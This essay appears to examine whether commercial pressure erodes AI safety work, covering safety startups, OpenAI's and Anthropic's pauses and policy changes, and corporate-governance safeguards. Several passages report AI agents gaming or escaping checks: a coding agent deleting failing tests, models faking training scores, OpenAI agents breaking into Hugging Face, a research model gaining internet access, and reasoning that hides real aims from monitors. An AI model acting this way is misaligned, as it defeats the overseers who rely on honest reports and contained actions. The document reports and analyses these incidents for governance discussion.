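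Acquisitions show the same preference more clearly. Within a few weeks in 2025, the security company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea for a reported $260 million, and SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security for about $250 million. These startups help businesses stop their AI systems from leaking data or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. The three deals totaled about $690 million, nineteen times the grant Redwood received from Coefficient.

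Most of these products are designed to protect the AI system from outsiders, which is reasonable for a bank with a chatbot. Access controls also limit what a model with hidden aims can do, but a filter that checks incoming documents for malicious instructions doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

Some buyers may want more than this after using agents for longer. Businesses first worried about what a chatbot might say, and they now also worry about what an agent might do, which is closer to what concerns safety researchers. But their worries changed because the products changed, not because customers had begun to plan for dangers they hadn't yet met.

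### Two companies that changed direction

Conjecture started in London in 2022 to do alignment research and pay for it with investment and product sales. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, had co-founded EleutherAI, which built open language models. Conjecture's first research included interpretability and theoretical work on how language models behave. One of its early products was Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool.

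A company can sell transcription, but it will learn little about alignment from customers who report misspelled names and missing sentences. To improve the product, engineers have to work on accuracy and speed, which takes time away from the research the product was supposed to fund. Ho warned of a similar problem in his post. He thought a company could combine ordinary automation with safety research only if the product needed the research to succeed, and that such products would be hard to find.

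By early 2023 Conjecture had moved its research to what it called cognitive emulation, which meant building AI systems that would reason in steps people can follow and stay within limits people understand. Customers don't seem to have caused that change. Conjecture's leaders had come to think that powerful AI was close and that their earlier research wouldn't be ready in time. When a company changes direction because it has learned something about the problem, it can be hard for outsiders to distinguish this from drift toward what customers want.

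Elicit, an assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers, grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded to study how AI could help people think through hard questions. Ought's researchers wanted to break down questions whose answers nobody could check into many small steps that people could check. This was fairly ambitious safety research, because people may one day have to supervise systems that know much more than they do. The researchers then built Elicit, partly to test these ideas in practice.

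The assistant became popular, and in 2023 it spun out of the nonprofit as a public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. It raised another $22 million in 2025. Its customers include scientists and drug companies that need to review hundreds of papers without missing an important one. Visible reasoning is useful to them because a reviewer who can see which sentence in which paper supports a claim can correct a mistake in seconds, and will pay more for a tool that allows this.

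This is one of the better examples of a business keeping part of its original purpose, but it keeps the part that customers can judge. A scientist can check the paper to see whether Elicit summarised it correctly. Ought had also wanted to know how to supervise reasoning that no single person could check, even with plenty of time. Drug companies don't need to know this, and a team with paying users will naturally spend its time on better searches and more accurate tables.

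### Where demand and severe risk overlap

Customer demand most clearly overlaps with work on severe risks when a failure loses customers money now and could become much worse later. Reward hacking is a good example. A business loses money when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, and a lab loses more when it trains a model on scores that the model has faked. In OpenAI's case, much the same behaviour led agents to break into another company. Customers will pay for better detection even if they disagree about how bad the worst case could be.

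A security company can also do a great deal of good by protecting labs' models from theft, which can harm both the lab and the public. But it may still sell too little protection, because a lab will stop buying more when the added cost exceeds the reduction in its own expected loss. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, a measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $520 million to society as a whole but only $20 million to the lab. If the measure costs $50 million, the lab has no financial reason to buy it.

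Demand is much weaker for products when customers can't tell whether they work. A business can count the facts a model invents, but a lab that buys a detector for hidden aims may see no alarms for a year and not know whether it has a safe model or a bad detector. The seller doesn't know either, so competition between sellers won't reliably improve the detectors. Somebody has to build models with known hidden aims, test the detectors on them, and publish the results even when they are embarrassing. Goodfire or Apollo might do this with money from other products, but customers are unlikely to insist on it.

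Demand can work against safety when a finding would stop a sale. A lab will pay to learn that a model cheats if it can then fix the cheating. It has less reason to pay for evidence that nobody knows how to fix it, since the sensible response might be to delay the model and give up the revenue. The incidents of 2026 made labs more willing to look for problems in their models. How they act on what they find depends on their commercial position, including at the two labs with the most at stake, which both began by promising to put safety before profit.

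## How OpenAI and Anthropic have fared under commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety among their stated aims, and both now earn billions of dollars from the technology their founders warned about. People on both sides of the argument over safety startups cite them. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, for example, lists OpenAI's history among the arguments against companies and cites Anthropic's refusal to drop safeguards for the US military as part of the answer.

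Moments when safety and revenue conflicted are the most informative. A lab can then give up revenue, give up safety, or avoid doing either. Delaying a release counts as giving up revenue, because a lab that releases a model six weeks late loses six weeks of sales and perhaps some customers.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit lab that would advance AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a rival with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. But training large models cost far more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In doing so, it gave up the independence from investors that its founders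 had presented as a protection, though it did not cancel any particular safety measure.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Its leaders, cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left during 2024, and by then the company had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing.

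If Leike's account is right, OpenAI gave up safety for money, since the chips his team didn't get could be used to train or run products. But most of the evidence comes from people who left unhappy, and the departures also followed a bitter fight in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Some of the work continued at Anthropic, a competitor, where Leike went on to lead similar research.

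In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. The clause relaxed no requirements immediately, but it gave OpenAI a written basis for doing so later.

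### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI was running models that could work on a problem for a very long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited number of staff use one of them. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month led OpenAI to take much more disruptive measures. It immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, it found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

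*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gives these two developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

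Some of the cost is permanent, because OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on its stronger models. It had previously monitored the runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It also mentioned as a weakness that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

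A second pause followed about a month later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026). The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

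OpenAI gave up time, and therefore money, for safety in both pauses, which is evidence against the claim that a commercial lab will never stop training. But it paused after its models had got out of their test environments, and a company whose agents attack other businesses also has to worry about lawsuits and losing customers. The second failure came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, so the first pause was evidently too short or too narrow to fix the problem.

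### Why Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning for founding it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that several groups can build powerful AI, so one careful person's refusal won't prevent it, and that the danger depends on how they build it. In his view, a careful company can therefore reduce the total risk if it develops good safety methods and other companies adopt them.

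Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He claims that a company operating this way can be net positive.

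There is some evidence that other labs copy Anthropic. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have now done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

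It is much harder to estimate how far Anthropic has sped up its rivals, because nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI would have moved without it. Amodei accepts both that a leading company has more influence and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Anthropic reduces risk when OpenAI copies one of its safety methods, but may increase it when a successful Claude product makes OpenAI hurry.

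Anthropic was more cautious about this at first. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it said it generally didn't publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which would make the delay one of the most expensive choices any lab has made for safety. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

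Anthropic's pitch to investors emphasized getting ahead of competitors. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 in Anthropic's own comparison. Several people in AI safety said they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company wouldn't push the frontier forward. Anthropic never published a promise in those words, and people still disagree about what its leaders said in private.

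Anthropic's leaders can say that they changed their tactics but not their aim, since their theory is that they should have influence over the leading companies. But acting on that theory is also the most profitable course, so a founder who had lost interest in safety and wanted to build the most valuable AI company would have made many of the same decisions after 2023.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic has to grow very fast to pay for them, even if its managers decide that AI is advancing too quickly. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei admitted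 the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

### Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to, say, help an amateur make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

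The table summarises the changes, mostly from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three. A general case that a model is below a danger threshold replaces fixed tests. A new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more testing, but no longer to stricter safeguards automatically. | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests, and fixed tests went out of date. The self-copying abilities it had first chosen didn't justify the stricter safeguards. |
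| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping states develop weapons. Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance. | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger at this level. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause. The strictest security standards become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish risk reports and safety goals. | If one careful lab stops, less careful ones will set the pace. |
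| 3.1, April 2026 | The threshold for automated research refers to the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. | Readers had found the wording unclear. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. | The log gives no separate reason. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. | To match the threat more closely. |
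| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Faster research doesn't meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing. | Some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows, and the threshold had been hard to define. |

Most of the early changes have reasonable technical explanations, and it would be unfair to assume that each one traded safety for money. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. A six-month testing interval may well allow better tests than a three-month one. Still, Anthropic usually relaxed a requirement when it had become difficult to meet. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard.

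Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished after stronger models had already come out. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

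Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to buy expensive safeguards or stop. They disliked the new version at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Its promise to pause had always contained an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

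Mowshowitz was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined the company in 2023 because it had promised to pause can't get those years back. Williams and Freund also worry that other labs will copy the weaker promise without the risk reports. If they do, Anthropic's influence will have made its competitors less careful.

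Anthropic's current policy still requires it to hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the danger well. The policy therefore doesn't require a delay in a close race with even one careless lab, the situation that worries people most, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

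Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in February and dropped only future ones, so the change didn't immediately make any model more dangerous. It did spare the company a later choice between an expensive safeguard and its place in the market. Anthropic cited competition rather than profit, but a lab that funds its research from sales can't easily separate the two. On balance, Anthropic traded safety for money, even if it is right that a pause by one lab would have achieved little.

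### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of Defense, one of its largest potential customers, unrestricted use of its models. The company had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but Amodei wouldn't allow the models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

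The designation threatened much more than one contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government had ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they couldn't do even unrelated business with it. Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and she permanently blocked the measures. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier. The government was then expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in another court.

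Anthropic gave up money to keep its safeguards and risked losing far more. Supporters of safety-minded companies have no better example. The contract was small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter was earning $200 million in about 26 hours, and its stand may have helped it recruit in the way Amodei describes. But nobody could have known in February that a judge would remove the penalties, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

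Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer would use an existing model. A lab may refuse to let an army use its AI for surveillance and still train its next model too quickly, because the refusal loses one customer while the pace of training affects its whole business. OpenAI also quickly signed its own deal with the Pentagon, which made it easier for the government to do without Anthropic. Whether OpenAI gave up any safeguards to get that deal depends on the terms.

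### Telling investors about faster AI research

Anthropic's policy treats automated AI research as a danger because it could produce dangerous systems faster than people can prepare for them. One way to reach the policy's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution, with further acceleration likely. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective computing power for training grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. A lab would have doubled its speed if it achieved the 81-fold increase in one year.

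*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic described this in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected of later models, although it had not observed the full doubling in current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

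Under the current policy, Anthropic responds with ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more testing and reporting. According to Williams and Freund, the same doubling defined Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research under the previous, stricter policy, and a model that reached that threshold would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by states. Anthropic now only recommends that standard to the industry as a whole. Anthropic's determination was about future models, so the old policy might not have stopped any training in November, but it would have set a deadline.

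Anthropic deserves credit for including expected progress in the threshold, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But the announcement cost it no money. A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and many investors would be pleased that its research was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. METR, an outside evaluator, had separately found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

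### Amodei's call to slow down

By then Amodei had already asked the industry to slow down, in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but that today's models would make the extra time useful.

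On 30 November Amodei proposed a law and announced further steps by Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. A six-week delay would use up almost half the lead of a lab whose closest rival is three months behind.

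If Amodei's account is complete, this is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. It delayed training for safety, though outsiders can't tell whether it was ready to start on the original date. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The law Amodei proposed would require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is starting with less than a quarter of that.

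David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains influence over its regulators and uses the rules to protect itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection, although he wants AI companies to face strong regulation. He noticed that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it.

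The charge is plausible for some kinds of rule. A law that required expensive audits of every AI company would hurt a new competitor more than Anthropic, which could pay for them with a few hours' revenue. But a limit on using the strongest models to build stronger ones would mainly restrict the companies that have such models and give others time to catch up. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. The details of a law are better evidence of who benefits than Amodei's motives are, and he may well both believe in the danger and benefit from the rules.

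Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

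### A lab that sells nothing

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid this pressure altogether. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and its founders said this would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

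Safe Superintelligence faced commercial pressure even without customers. Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Investors who value a company without revenue at $32 billion expect it to eventually sell something extremely valuable. They can be more patient than customers, but they wouldn't profit from a safe system that is never sold.

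In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. He had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could learn what powerful systems were like and prepare for them. He also argued that his company could keep up in research with less money, because larger labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and build products.

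At the end of 2025 the company still had no product and had published little about its research. It had avoided the choices that troubled OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders had very little evidence for judging its safety work. Selling a model exposes a lab to customers' demands, but it also gives thousands of people a chance to find the model's faults.

### What two labs can tell a founder

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up money for safety, and both have weakened promises that threatened their position. Even a much clearer pattern would be weak evidence about commercialisation in general, because nobody knows what would have happened to either lab without it. If OpenAI had stayed a pure nonprofit, it might have kept its superalignment team, or it might have run out of money and left Google to lead the field.

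The two histories aren't independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies compete for the same customers and staff, and each company's safety policy takes its rivals' behaviour into account. People also discuss these two because they became enormous, so a lab that turned down investors on principle and closed after two years would be missing from the argument.

The profit motive is also hard to separate from a lab's belief that it has to stay ahead. Anthropic defended version 3.0 by saying that a careful lab that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. A government lab or a rich charity could reason the same way and race just as hard.

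The labs depend on investors and fast growth in large part because they need hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. A small company that tests models or sells monitoring software has no such need. If an evaluator stops work for a month to fix a mistake, no rival gains a lead in building superintelligence, although a less demanding evaluator may take the contract.

A small safety startup is less able to risk losing a customer than Anthropic, which could risk a $200 million contract because it had many others. Suppose a startup earns $10 million a year, split equally among four labs, and one lab demands that it leave an embarrassing result out of a report. If the startup refuses, it may lose a quarter of its income and have to lay off a quarter of its staff.

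The labs' experience with written promises is more relevant to a founder. Anthropic could rewrite its policy because its own chief executive proposed the changes and its board approved them, after consulting the trust. A startup's founders will also find sincere reasons to change a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Before anyone offers them a contract, they can write down which ones they would refuse, but the promise will be much stronger if somebody else can enforce it.

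## Whether legal safeguards can hold a company to its purpose

Founders who worry about mission drift often look for a legal structure to prevent it. They can choose a corporate form with a public purpose, limit investors' returns, let an outside body appoint directors, or reserve board seats for people whose job is to defend the mission. How well any of these works depends mostly on who can enforce it and whether they would want to.

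### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Many American startups incorporate in Delaware, and so did Anthropic. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Alongside that benefit and the shareholders' returns, its directors must weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. (A "B Corp" is something else: a company with a certificate from a private organisation, which may or may not be a PBC.)

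The statute doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a testing company's board has to choose between publishing a damaging result and keeping the customer. A court will accept either choice if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company isn't in itself a conflict. Even if the directors fail this test, the failure counts as disloyalty or bad faith only if they had a conflict or the charter provides for it, so they will rarely have to pay damages.

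These lenient rules protect a board whether it puts safety or profit first. In an ordinary corporation, investors might sue directors who turned down a profitable deal for the public's sake. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Anthropic's public benefit corporation status as protection against such suits.

The people a safety company hopes to protect can't sue over how it balances profit against its purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. In a young company, those shareholders are mostly the founders and investors, who either made the disputed decision or expect to profit from it.

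To sue over a listed company's purpose, shareholders must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would cost $30 billion. Since the company listed in November, about 22,500 shares have been enough, based on the 20 November closing price of $88.91 reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Some employees and safety donors probably own that many. They would still have to meet other conditions for suing and persuade a court that no sensible person could have approved the decision.

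Shareholders may also lack the information to bring a case. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit only every two years, using standards that its own board chooses, and Delaware doesn't make it publish the report. Dropping the public purpose has become easier too. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required special votes for certain amendments and mergers, but the state removed that requirement in 2020. A majority of the voting shares can now usually delete the purpose, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

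Most research on PBCs and similar companies doesn't examine the decisions their boards make. Many states require benefit corporations to publish reports, but when Haskell Murray, a professor of business law, looked for these reports in 2015, he found that fewer than one in ten companies had complied. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied early investments in PBCs formed in Delaware between 2013 and 2019 and found that ordinary venture capital firms were funding them in significant numbers. The form evidently doesn't deter investors, perhaps because they expect it to change very little.

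It would be hard to show that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes how a company behaves. Founders who choose this form probably care more about their purpose already, so a PBC that behaves well might have done the same as an ordinary corporation. A better study would compare what similar companies that converted at different times did when pursuing their purpose became expensive.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its controlling nonprofit

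When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. Anything beyond the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* objected that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment pushes a company towards strategies that would return far more than that if they worked. This can happen if aiming for 1,000 times gives the company a better chance of reaching at least 100 than aiming for 100 does, because investors will then want it to aim for 1,000.

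In other cases the cap has the opposite effect. Suppose a cautious plan has a 50% chance of returning 50 times the investment, and a wild one has a 5% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the cautious plan returns 25 times the investment on average and the wild one 50 times. Capping returns at 100 times the investment lowers the wild plan's average to 5 times, so investors should prefer the cautious one. The more serious weakness of OpenAI's cap was how high it was. Until their investment had grown a hundredfold, investors had the same reasons to want growth as in any other company.

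The cap also lasted only as long as OpenAI could raise money with it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that could fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The investors whom the cap was meant to limit could therefore require OpenAI to remove it before they paid more.

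The nonprofit's control had failed a harder test in November 2023, when its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which the board had no power to prevent, and he was back within five days. Money may have influenced the employees, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, but the board had also explained its decision very badly.

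In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. Former employees and others objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities and can take them to court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Nobody can be sure how much the foundation gave up, because under the caps it might eventually have received most of OpenAI's profits or nothing, depending on whether the company ever earned enough to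 pay its investors their maximum.

The attorneys general obtained terms much stricter than PBC law. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. Unlike an ordinary PBC's duties, these terms have a public enforcer, but an attorney general has to notice a breach and be willing to fight a very powerful company over it. When the restructuring closed, the boards of the Foundation and the company also had almost the same members, so in most disputes the Foundation's directors would have had to overrule themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not serve on the company's board.

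### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave power over its board to people with no money at stake. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the company organised itself as a public benefit corporation, then created a special class of shares, Class T, for a trust to hold. The shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

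loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who chose each director shortly before the share sale. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, which is a majority. But one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May, so the Trust's appointees had three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break a tie. The seat was still empty in late October. For about five months, then, the trustees had the right to a majority on the board without having one, and nobody but the trustees could fill the seat.

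The trustees' choice of colleagues also matters. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, was an alignment researcher, but he left in 2024. The current trustees can ask experts for technical advice, and people who have run large institutions may be better at standing up to a chief executive. But they may struggle to tell when a reassuring technical explanation is wrong.

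The fifth seat on the Trust has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might later want a well-paid job at Anthropic have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own none of its shares. Cuéllar's move alone doesn't show that he had been too friendly to the company.

The share sale introduced new limits on the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its disclosure to investors, confirms that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. It also describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Other employees receive shares that let them vote on a few specific questions.

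One of those questions is who fills the Trust's fourth seat. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one "designated" director, or the Trust's decision to remove that director if it doesn't allege misconduct. The employees then decide. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of its board.

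If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders disagreed, the three directors the founders elect would presumably vote to keep him, so the Trust would need the votes of all four of its own directors. If the designated director sided with the founders and the Trust tried to replace that director, the committee could send the question to the staff. In Mowshowitz's summary, the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

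There is a reasonable argument for giving employees this vote. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 without one, and a formal vote at least gives trustees a chance to make their case. Employees may also know more than any trustee about whether a model is dangerous. But most of Anthropic's staff own shares, and a sudden change of leadership over safety could cost them a lot of money.

The filing also provides that once most of the founders have left and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so a hostile buyer would need at least two rounds of elections to replace most of them. If the Class T stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder would choose most of the directors.

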